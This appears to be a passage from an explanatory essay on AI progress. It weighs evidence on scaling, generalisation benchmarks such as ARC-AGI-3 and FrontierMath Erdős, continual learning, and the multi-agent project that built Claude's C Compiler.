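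The amount of reasoning needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen too. OpenAI said that in its own evaluations, GPT-5 outperformed its earlier reasoning model o3 while writing 50 to 80% fewer tokens. Users may use the freed tokens for harder problems.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

In 2025, two OpenAI releases persuaded many people that scaling had stopped working. GPT-4.5, released in February, was the company's largest model so far, but smaller reasoning models beat it at mathematics and programming. GPT-5 followed in August, and Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* called it "uneventful".

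GPT-5 was a poor test of scale, because Epoch estimated that it probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. For GPT-4.5, later figures allow a better answer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to Pachocki by publishing the loss curve of Anthropic, where he is now chief science officer. He also compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives his figures for four OpenAI models:

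| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored ten points higher, so scaling up pretraining still raised scores in 2025. But OpenAI gained more from RL and longer reasoning. With almost no change in loss, o1 scored 15 points higher than GPT-4o, and o3 scored 22 points higher. Anthropic's models show the same pattern, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scoring 130 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 140 at nearly equal loss.

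### Progress since 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch reports that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year instead of 8. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. These scores are strong evidence against the claim that overall progress had stalled by 2025. But the index covers only what benchmarks test, and a ten-point rise may not be equally useful at every level.

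OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year. These rates come from *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), by Cotra and Denain of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and are based on OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 had barely lower loss than GPT-4, which is almost three years older. It concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress between the two models came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning.

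The sevenfold acceleration is less certain than the direction of the trend. OpenAI measures the loss on a fixed sample of its own code, and the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI admits the sample is small. Adding more code to the training data would lower this loss without necessarily making the model better at predicting other text. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the loss per token can stay level while the model improves. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the new tokenizer accounts for some of the flat stretch. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though the newsletter doubts it.

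Raschka (2026) thinks the chart confirms his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, but would like to see it with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of date. The argument about scale needs that version, because a chart by date can't separate the effect of a larger training run from that of a better method. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, without saying how much came from each. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25, so these Claude models improved greatly on GPT-4 with at most about five times its compute.

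The rise in the index and the fall in loss also sped up at different times. The index sped up in 2024, while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. When the loss began to fall quickly in 2026, the index did not speed up much, rising about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. The faster fall in loss may take longer to affect benchmark scores.

### Does reinforcement learning count as scaling?

If scaling means larger networks and more text, the critics were largely right about 2023 to 2025. Such scaling contributed little to OpenAI's gains, and the company needed another kind of training to improve its models. Marcus had said that pure scaling would not be enough, although he expected symbolic reasoning to be what was missing.

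Supporters of transformers reply that RL adjusts the weights of the same kind of network and that its results improve with compute, so developers are scaling RL too. This seems right about architecture, since the step from GPT-4o to o3 did not require replacing the transformer. However, if supporters count every new method as scaling, no failure of an old method could count against their view. They can avoid this problem by naming the ingredients in advance, such as pretraining, RL, written reasoning and tools. A method that changed the weights during use would then be an addition, and critics could fairly say they had called for it.

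The two companies' chief scientists also differ over how much RL contributes. Pachocki says RL draws out what pretraining has already put into a model, so he treats loss as the best guide to progress. Mint's *Explained* quotes him conceding that a chain of thought greatly increases capabilities without lowering perplexity. Kaplan considers this a serious weakness of loss as a measure, because a developer could build a much more capable system at the same loss. Their figures can't show whether RL teaches a new ability or makes a very rare one reliable, but an ability that appears once in ten thousand attempts is of little use to someone using the model.

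A stronger objection from critics is that many benchmarks consist of questions whose answers a computer can check, and RL works best on such questions. The faster rise of the index since 2024 may therefore overstate how much models have improved at problems for which nobody has built a checker.

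## Can these models solve problems unlike those they were trained on?

A high benchmark score doesn't show that a model can handle a new kind of problem, because its developer may have trained it on thousands of problems like those in the benchmark. Many critics think such training explains most of the progress. They think a neural network interpolates, which means it does well on questions close to its training examples and badly on questions far from them. If they are right, further training will make more problems familiar but won't produce a system that can handle unfamiliar ones.

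### The interpolation objection

Marcus made this argument in 1998, before transformers existed. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers but showed them only even numbers, which end in 0. The networks copied new even numbers correctly, but when he gave them an odd number such as 1111, they returned 1110. A person who saw the same examples would guess that the rule was to copy the number, but the networks never learned to copy the last digit because it had always been 0 in training.

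Taken literally, the claim that networks only interpolate is false. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) showed in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that when each example has more than about a hundred numbers, a new example almost never lies between the old ones. So the objection has to be that a model can reuse or slightly adapt solutions it has seen, but can't find one that uses a different kind of method.

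This is hard to test because developers keep their training data secret. Even with the data, a search for a test question would miss translated or reworded versions. Reinforcement learning also adds practice problems that outsiders never see. Researchers have tried to address these difficulties by training their own networks, using problems larger than any likely to be in the training data, keeping test questions private, and using problems that nobody had solved.

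### Multiplication and puzzles of increasing size

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and two four-digit numbers 4% of the time. They then gave GPT-3 further training on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it was trained on, which included three digits by three and four digits by two, but it was right about 2% of the time on four digits by three. Training it on the written working as well did not help it with larger numbers.

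To find out why, Dziri and colleagues drew each calculation as a graph of steps and checked which parts of the graph had also appeared in training. The model's correct answers tended to come from problems whose parts had appeared often. They concluded that the model was matching familiar fragments and had not learned the general method. This is good evidence that one network trained on worked examples failed to generalise, but weaker evidence about models trained with RL, which rewards a correct answer however the model reached it.

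Two years later, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested models that had received such training. Their paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), used four puzzles that they could make harder in small steps. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A tower of N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, so seven disks take 127 and ten take 1,023. The team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its written reasoning, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with the standard model V3.

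On the easiest puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On the largest, every model's accuracy fell to zero. The reasoning models began to write less as the puzzles approached that size, although they had tokens to spare. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi made little difference.

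Another puzzle, River Crossing, is more relevant to interpolation. Pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, with rules about who may be left with whom. Claude could make about a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but it went wrong after about four in a River Crossing puzzle that needs only 11. The team suggested that River Crossing puzzles above the smallest size are rare on the web, so the model had seldom seen them in training. In *A knockout blow for LLMs?* (2025), Marcus took the results to confirm what he had been saying since 1998.

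The best-known reply is *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Its human author, Alex Lawsen, credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen pointed out that the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three have no solution, yet the scoring counted them as the model's failures. He also argued that long solutions to the Tower of Hanoi don't fit within the output limit. When he asked models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they wrote correct ones.

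Lawsen is right about the unsolvable puzzles, but his point about length explains only some of the failures. The limit was 64,000 tokens. If a move takes about ten tokens, the 32,767 moves for 15 disks would not fit, but the 1,023 moves for ten disks would fit easily, and the models failed there too. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a rerun by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues later in 2025, supports this reading. Models still struggled with about eight disks when they had to give only a few moves at a time. When the researchers used only River Crossing puzzles that can be solved, models solved some with more than 100 pairs.

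So the River Crossing result was largely a mistake in the test. The failure on the Tower of Hanoi was real, but it is poor evidence about unfamiliar problems, because the solution is in many textbooks and the Apple team had supplied it. The models failed to follow a known method for hundreds of steps without an error, much like the Qwen3 models in the permutation task. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the problem sizes at which they failed are weak evidence about current models.

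### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet designed ARC-AGI so that stored knowledge would help as little as possible. Each task in the first version, from 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one task, the rule is to fill every area enclosed by a green outline with yellow. Every task has its own rule, and ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, doesn't publish the tasks it uses for official scores.

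ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, uses the same format, but a task may combine several rules or have a rule that changes with the context. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and people could solve all of the games.

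On the first version, GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. An early version of o3 reached 75.7% that December, or 87.5% with far more computation. On the second, the best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 competition scored 24%, according to Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*. The third version started near zero, with 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7 in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Results* page gives these later scores:

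| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
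| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

Critics can find support in this table. In July, GPT-5.6 had nearly perfect scores on the grid puzzles but did badly at the games, so its skill at the puzzles did not carry over. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, almost matches Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the first two versions but scores 2.55% on the third, compared with Sonnet's 72.44%. Some of that gap may exist because the ARC-AGI-3 scores come from two different harnesses.

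Developers can also train models on the format without seeing the hidden tasks. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues concluded that the reasoning of leading models was still limited by what their training had covered. One of their reasons was that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly called the number 3 green in its reasoning, although ARC Prize gives models the grids as numbers and mentions neither ARC nor colours. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC data. But each hidden task has its own rule, so training on the format can't supply the answers.

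### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's largest GPT-6 model, scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes, like a person who forgets the game after every turn and has to rely on a notebook. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and compacts a long history so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

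OpenAI had complained about this in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was kept and its history compacted. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out such company-specific settings to keep the comparison fair.

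The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", and 62.7% in the Standard harness with the effort at its maximum. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, up from the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in July, a very large rise in eight weeks. Many news reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW acknowledged that its own coverage had made this mistake. The November scores in the table probably come from the Provider Adapter, since the same page lists GPT-6 at 99.95%.

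The higher score seems more relevant to the interpolation objection. Both harnesses used the same weights, and keeping the model's own reasoning gives it no information about a game beyond what it learned by playing. The gap between the scores therefore reflects Astra's memory more than its ability to work out unfamiliar rules. However, ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage with the Standard harness.

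Astra also succeeded without trying everything. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also describes how the model wrote the rules of each game in a compact notation of its own. When it could run code, it wrote a program for a maze game and extended the program as it encountered guards and patrols. Here a neural network wrote the symbols itself, though Marcus has long said that neural networks lack this sort of symbolic reasoning.

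OpenAI said in its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement that the model "saturates" the test. ARC Prize agrees that Astra meets the challenge the games set and calls it a "step-function change" in what leading models can do. It does not claim that Astra is AGI, and said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove that. The games are small and have fixed rules and goals, unlike most situations outside a test. In its assessment, which Chollet reviewed before publication, ARC Prize credits Astra with "meaningful progress towards generalization". This is noticeably more favourable than what he and his colleagues wrote in January.

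### Open problems in mathematics

A model can't copy the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. AI companies announced several solutions to such problems in 2026, including ten results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The mathematician Terence Tao objected that companies announce successes but not failures, and often don't disclose the cost or how much mathematicians helped. A solution may also turn out to exist already in an obscure paper.

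Adamczewski and Bloom designed a test to address these complaints in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. He picked those that looked hardest and most interesting, and only those whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It gets one attempt, with no human help or internet access, and may spend up to $300 and 72 hours.

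GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Astra's total rose to five after further attempts with larger budgets. Those attempts cost over $220,000 altogether, and 172 of the attempts were on 56 conjectures that Astra never resolved.

One of the five is a question Erdős posed in 1931 about sets of n positive whole numbers in which no two different subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4, 8. He asked how small the largest number in such a set can be. Doubling each time makes it 2^(n−1), half of 2^n, and mathematicians had found sets in which it was about 0.22 times 2^n. Erdős conjectured that the ratio of the largest number to 2^n could not fall below some fixed positive number. Astra disproved this by showing that suitable sets can make the ratio as small as one likes. The disproof cost $405, so it doesn't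 count towards the benchmark score.

The variety among the repeated solutions also helps rule out recall. Astra disproved one conjecture in all six attempts and proved another in all four, and on a first look Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments for each. A model reciting a memorised proof would more likely have given the same one every time. But Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a solution to an open problem may be a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed, and that experts need time to judge how new the ideas are.

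To avoid contamination, the First Proof project used ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but whose proofs they had not published. In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves, and expert referees marked the proofs without knowing their source. For seven of the ten problems, at least one proof received a passing grade.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not yet made public. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI said that results without one could contain errors, according to TNW's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says the release solved many of its 68 problems at once. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of them. That figure isn't comparable with Astra's two, because the 17 were solved without a fixed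 budget. A Lean proof settles whether the argument is valid, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended problem, as Bloom did for the problems Epoch formalised itself. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* mentions, but doesn't assess, a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis claimed in November, which shouldn't count as evidence until mathematicians have checked it.

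### What remains of the objection

These results are hard to reconcile with the view that models can only return or slightly alter solutions they have seen. Astra's proofs may recombine known techniques, but so does most published mathematics. If recombination can settle a question that mathematicians had worked on for decades, relying on it is a weak reason to think transformers fall short of AGI.

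A better version of the objection is that the models may need far more practice than people do. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a model takes within a game, but not the training that prepared it for games in general. Chollet's 2019 definition counts both. The members of the public who played the games had not trained for them, whereas nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar games Astra played in RL. Astra may learn a new game faster than people only because it has had an enormous amount of earlier practice. For this reason, existing models' scores on the day a new kind of test appears, which were below 1% for ARC-AGI-3, are more informative than their successors' scores six months later.

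This matters less to someone who defines AGI by useful work, as long as developers can arrange the practice. Practice is harder to arrange for work that a computer can't check, so success at games and proofs is weaker evidence about how well models will do such work.

Mathematicians also have to decide what to prove. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the statement of an important lemma is often much harder than proving it. Their benchmark supplied the statement of every problem, so Astra never had to discover one.

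## Can a model learn on the job if its weights are fixed?

People get better at a job by doing it. A language model's training normally ends before anyone uses the model, so what it works out during use is not stored in its weights. Gaining lasting knowledge or skills during use is called continual learning, and many critics think its absence is the main flaw in current systems. Developers have several partial substitutes for it.

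### The objection

Dwarkesh Patel argued in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that language models can't learn on the job the way people do. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get them to tidy transcripts and pick out clips, and rated them five out of ten. His human editors became very good because they noticed small things and adjusted. With a model, he could only rewrite the instructions. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong.

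In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Sutton argued more broadly that a model can say how it expects a user to reply, but doesn't change if the user replies differently. Dwarkesh Patel, the host, answered that models do adjust within a session, such as when they drop a failing approach to a mathematics problem.

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, who have since founded a company called Oak Lab, gave another reason in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026). They argued that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so everything an agent knows is a rough approximation, and it has to keep adapting to the part of the world it is in. If so, no amount of training before release would be enough. This is a good argument that a general intelligence has to keep adapting, but it doesn't show that the changes have to be in the weights.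 Javed thinks some can be in the context, but not all. He points to people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and, over two or three years, learn to walk again by watching their feet.

### How much more data models need

Ilya Sutskever complained on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" despite far more training data. The organisers of the BabyLM challenge, a 2023 competition to train language models on little text, estimated that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, according to its 2024 report. That is roughly 11 trillion words, or about 100,000 times as many as the child encounters.

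The comparison is not entirely fair, since a child also sees, hears and handles things, and no child learns as many subjects as Llama 3. Evolution may also have given people a head start. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, which could explain why a teenager can drive after ten hours of practice. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, so he concludes that people have a better way of learning.

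Transformers don't always need trillions of words. The best entries in the BabyLM competition were small transformers that outscored models trained on that much text. The competition's tests mainly covered grammar and basic language understanding, so the results are weak evidence of how much data a model needs to learn programming or medicine.

Poor data efficiency also matters less when a developer can train a model once and run millions of copies. It matters most for knowledge specific to one workplace. A human editor may understand what Patel wants after ten corrections. A model that needs a thousand examples could not learn from those ten even if its weights could change.

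Patel draws a stronger conclusion in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). He notes that AI companies pay for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or Excel. He argues that either models will soon learn such things on the job, which would make this training pointless, or they won't, and AGI is not imminent. This choice seems too simple, because people also go through years of schooling before they learn on the job.

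### Learning in the context window

A model shown a few worked examples in its prompt can often do the same task on a new case. Researchers call this in-context learning, and the attention formula helps to explain it. Without the exponential and the division that makes the weights add up to one, the position with query q receives

Σⱼ vⱼ(kⱼ · q) = (Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ) q

The sum in brackets is a matrix that the layer builds from the input text, and it acts on the query as a matrix of trained weights would. One training step on a simple linear prediction problem, starting from weights of zero, produces a matrix of the same form, with the examples' answers in place of v and their inputs in place of k. Von Oswald and colleagues used this in 2022 to show that an attention layer can imitate a step of training. The match is exact only for this simplified attention.

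Nothing learned this way outlasts the context. It is also expensive, because each new token has to be compared with all the earlier ones.

Steven Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* that fixed weights impose a deeper limit. Suppose a developer removed linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training data, and then put a linear algebra textbook in its context. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the book. Eigenvectors make sense only to someone who already understands matrices, and every forward pass would have to rebuild that understanding within a fixed number of layers. He thinks the model's own notes would not help, because they would only add more text to the textbook.

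One commenter replied that the model could write explanations that its early layers can use directly, so that later passes start from a simpler description. The proofs about chains of thought support this in principle, because written steps remove the limit on depth. Byrnes accepts that a model could simulate any computation this way, but doubts that it would understand what it was doing. He says nobody has run the experiment. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in context on ARC-AGI-3, but those rules are much shallower than linear algebra.

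### Notes and retrieval

Notes and files last beyond a session, but the model has to use tokens to write and reread them, and anything it leaves out is lost. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, summarises a long session to free up space. Patel found that it would often then undo an optimisation they had worked hard on together, because the summary left out the reason for it. Astra scored much lower on ARC-AGI-3 with the harness that carried forward only its notes than with the other harness, which suggests how much notes can lose.

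With retrieval, the software stores past material outside the model, searches it at each request and puts only the most relevant passages into the context. The store can be very large, and each request still takes fairly little compute. But the search may miss what matters or return something out of date. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) argues that an agent must also reconstruct the information it keeps and use it within a limited budget. Many memory tests consist only of questions about old conversations. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) instead tests whether an agent acts on the latest value of a fact that has changed.

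Remembering facts is different from getting better at a job. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures improvement by giving agents sequences of related tasks in six domains, including software engineering, epidemiology and poker. In one domain, the agent answers questions about an unfamiliar database. It should need fewer queries as it learns how the tables are related, until a migration renames columns and makes some of its knowledge wrong.

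*Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) explains how the benchmark separates learning from initial ability. Each system does the whole sequence of tasks twice, once keeping its memory and once with its memory wiped after every task. Its gain is its reward with memory minus its reward without it. For example, if an agent scored 0.7 on the fifth task with its memory and 0.5 without it, its gain from the first four tasks would be 0.2.

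Leaving all the earlier experience in the context worked better than dedicated memory systems on both reward and gain. The failures were of two kinds. One model forecast sales too high, overcorrected, and then returned to its first mistake instead of trying something in between. Another agent, with a notepad, dismissed relevant definitions as belonging to a different study. These results are evidence against current memory software more than against learning in context. Asawa acknowledges that the tasks were of medium length, so they don't show that leaving everything in the context would still work better over months of work.

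### Updating the weights

Developers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further, in this case on data from its use. The new knowledge then lasts and takes up no room in the context. But the developer has to collect the data, run the training and check the result. A model that learned separately for each customer would also need separate weights for each one.

The old problem with this method is catastrophic forgetting. The same weights serve many skills, and training on a new example changes them to reduce the error on that example alone, without protecting what the model could do before. Developers can reduce the damage by mixing in old data or by training on large batches. According to Javed, the programming tool Cursor updates its autocomplete model with large batches of data from many users. Batch training doesn't help someone who wants to teach their own copy one specific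 thing.

Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable". He would have the network learn a separate step size for each weight, so that most weights barely move when it learns something new. His group's algorithm, continual backprop, also keeps adding new units with random weights, because a network that trains for a long time can lose its ability to learn. Javed says the full method could be used for a language model, but only if a new one is trained from scratch. They have not yet shown that it works at the scale of language models.

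Some people who replied to Patel's June essay think the obstacle is smaller. One, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects companies to fine-tune models on data from real work weekly and eventually daily. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks people also learn at work mainly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting. In his view, models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but these are differences of degree. He suspects that ordinary fine-tuning with a little RL would solve Patel's transcript problem, and that nobody has turned it into an easy-to-use product.

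Adding a small set of weights takes less computation than retraining the whole network. *RPMem* (2026) describes a memory held in parameters that carries information from one session to the next. On PERMA, which tests whether a model keeps track of a user's current preferences, five base models were each 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate with this memory than with either no history or the full history, whichever did better. This is encouraging for memory in weights, since the full history contained the same information. But remembering a user's preferences is easier than learning a trade.

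### Layers that learn while they read

In test-time training, part of the network changes as the model processes a text. Sun and colleagues (2024) designed a layer whose memory is a small model. The layer takes a training step on each piece of text as it arrives, which stores information from the text in the small model's weights.

Titans, which Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni at Google published at the end of 2024, combines such a memory with ordinary attention. For each token, the memory network M predicts the value v from the key k, with error ‖M(k) − v‖². Tokens that require a larger change to M to reduce this error count as more surprising and alter the memory more, while old contents gradually fade. In tests of finding a fact in a long text, Titans worked with contexts of more than two million tokens.

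The memory has a fixed size, so the computation per token doesn't grow as the model reads more, but later material can overwrite earlier material. The memory also usually resets with each new text, which makes it closer to a better context window than to learning a job. A developer could save it between sessions, but errors would then build up too.

Nested Learning, from Behrouz and colleagues in 2025, treats a network and its training as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. In their design, Hope, some blocks update often and others rarely, so new information need not immediately overwrite older knowledge. The published language models had at most about 1.3 billion weights. The results show that the idea can work in small models, but they don't establish whether it can give a frontier model years of experience.

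### Did the compiler project learn?

The agents that wrote the C compiler had no memory of earlier sessions. Carlini says in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that each of nearly 2,000 sessions began in a fresh container with no context. The agent had to work out the state of the project from the code, the READMEs and the progress files, which it was instructed to update often. When stuck on a bug, agents often kept a running list of failed approaches.

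The project used 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens, an average of about a million read and 70,000 written per session. Some of that reading was new code and test results, but Carlini says agents also spent significant time getting their bearings.

One answer to the objection is that the project as a whole learned. Later sessions built on earlier code and could avoid approaches that had already failed. Companies also keep much of their knowledge in documents and procedures, and carry on when employees leave. If the standard is useful work, it hardly matters that no session remembered the previous one.

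The other answer is that the files mostly stored finished work, not skill. The last session used the same weights as the first. A bricklayer with amnesia could likewise finish a wall by continuing from the last row, without getting better at bricklaying. To test whether the notes held transferable skill, someone could ask teams of agents to write a compiler for another language and give one team the old notes but not the old code. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

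Both answers seem right, but they address different questions. The project shows that a model with fixed weights can complete long work of this kind, but not that it can become an expert through practice. Patel also acknowledges that written memory suits software unusually well. Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini had automated tests check each change. Such a test can preserve a lesson even if no agent reads the explanation, but nobody can write one that checks whether an essay sounds like Patel.

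### Would a fix still be a transformer?

Notes, retrieval and fine-tuning don't change the transformer architecture, while a small set of extra weights adds to it. Titans is a hybrid because it keeps attention and adds a different kind of memory. Hope departs further from the standard design.

Patel summarizes Sutton as saying that language models will need "some new architecture" to learn continually. But the solution Sutton describes, like Goertzel's objection, is mainly about how the weights change, and Javed's answer implies that this solution could be used to train a transformer. Asawa suspects that adding continual learning to models not designed for it is a sunk-cost fallacy, and he would redesign the architecture, data and algorithms together.

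The ability to learn on the job may also come in stages. In a December essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel predicted that companies would release something they called continual learning in 2026, but that matching how well people learn might take another five to ten years.

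## How did a team of models write a C compiler, and how good is it?

Some programmers took Claude's C Compiler (CCC) as proof that agents can now build serious software, while others called it a slow, expensive copy of existing programs. Both sides could point to real results, because some parts of the compiler worked much better than others.

### From C to machine code

C is the language in which programmers wrote Linux and much other basic software. Take a C function that receives two whole numbers, a and b, adds them in the line `int c = a + b;` and returns c. A compiler processes that line in stages:

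1. The preprocessor carries out the instructions that begin with #, such as pasting in header files, which declare functions that other files define. It also replaces macros, which are names that stand for pieces of text. If the program defined b as a macro for 4, the line would become `int c = a + 4;`.
2. The parser splits the line into seven symbols (int, c, =, a, +, b and the semicolon) and arranges them in a tree. At the top is the declaration of c, and below it an addition with a and b as its branches. The compiler should also check types at about this point, and reject the line if b were something that can't be added, such as a struct, which is a group of variables.
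3. The compiler turns the tree into an intermediate representation, a list of simple instructions that don't depend on the processor. In the usual form, static single assignment (SSA), each name receives a value only once. The line becomes something like t3 = add t1, t2.
4. The optimiser rewrites the list so that it gives the same results in less time. The function returns c immediately, so c needs no storage of its own.
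5. The code generator chooses instructions for a particular processor. On an ordinary PC, the addition can be a single instruction, `leal (%rdi,%rsi), %eax`, which adds the contents of two registers (small, very fast storage slots in the processor) and puts the sum in a third.
6. The assembler translates that instruction into three bytes, 8D 04 37 in hexadecimal, and writes them to an object file.
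7. The linker joins the object files into one program. If another file calls the function, the assembler can't know the function's final address. It leaves a gap and adds a note, called a relocation, that tells the linker how to fill it.

The intermediate representation makes it easier to support several processors, because adding another mainly requires a new code generator and assembler. In LLVM, a widely used collection of compiler tools, the C front end, Clang, translates C into an intermediate representation, and other tools turn that into object files.

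Programmers often use "compiler" to mean only the stages up to the code generator, and rely on an existing assembler and linker for the rest. Anthropic's claim about Linux depends on this narrower meaning.

### The specification and the loop

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, published his account of the project on 5 February 2026. He had asked for an optimising C compiler, written from scratch in Rust using only the standard library. It had to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and be compatible with GCC, the compiler developers normally use to build Linux. It also had to support several kinds of processor. Carlini specified some of the design, including an intermediate representation in SSA form, but gave no details of how to build it.

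A coding agent normally stops after a while and waits for a person to reply. To keep the agent working, Carlini wrote a short shell script that ran Claude Code with a fixed prompt and restarted it whenever it finished. The prompt told the model to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work, decide what to do next and continue until the result was perfect. The loop was written to run forever, but one agent accidentally ended its own loop by killing every shell process on its machine.

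Sixteen of these loops ran in parallel, each in its own container, an isolated environment with its own files. The agents shared the code through git, a program that records changes and combines the work of several people. To claim a task, an agent put a text file named after it, such as parse_if_statement.txt, in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, git accepted the first file and the second agent had to choose another task. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes with its own, uploaded the result and removed its text file.

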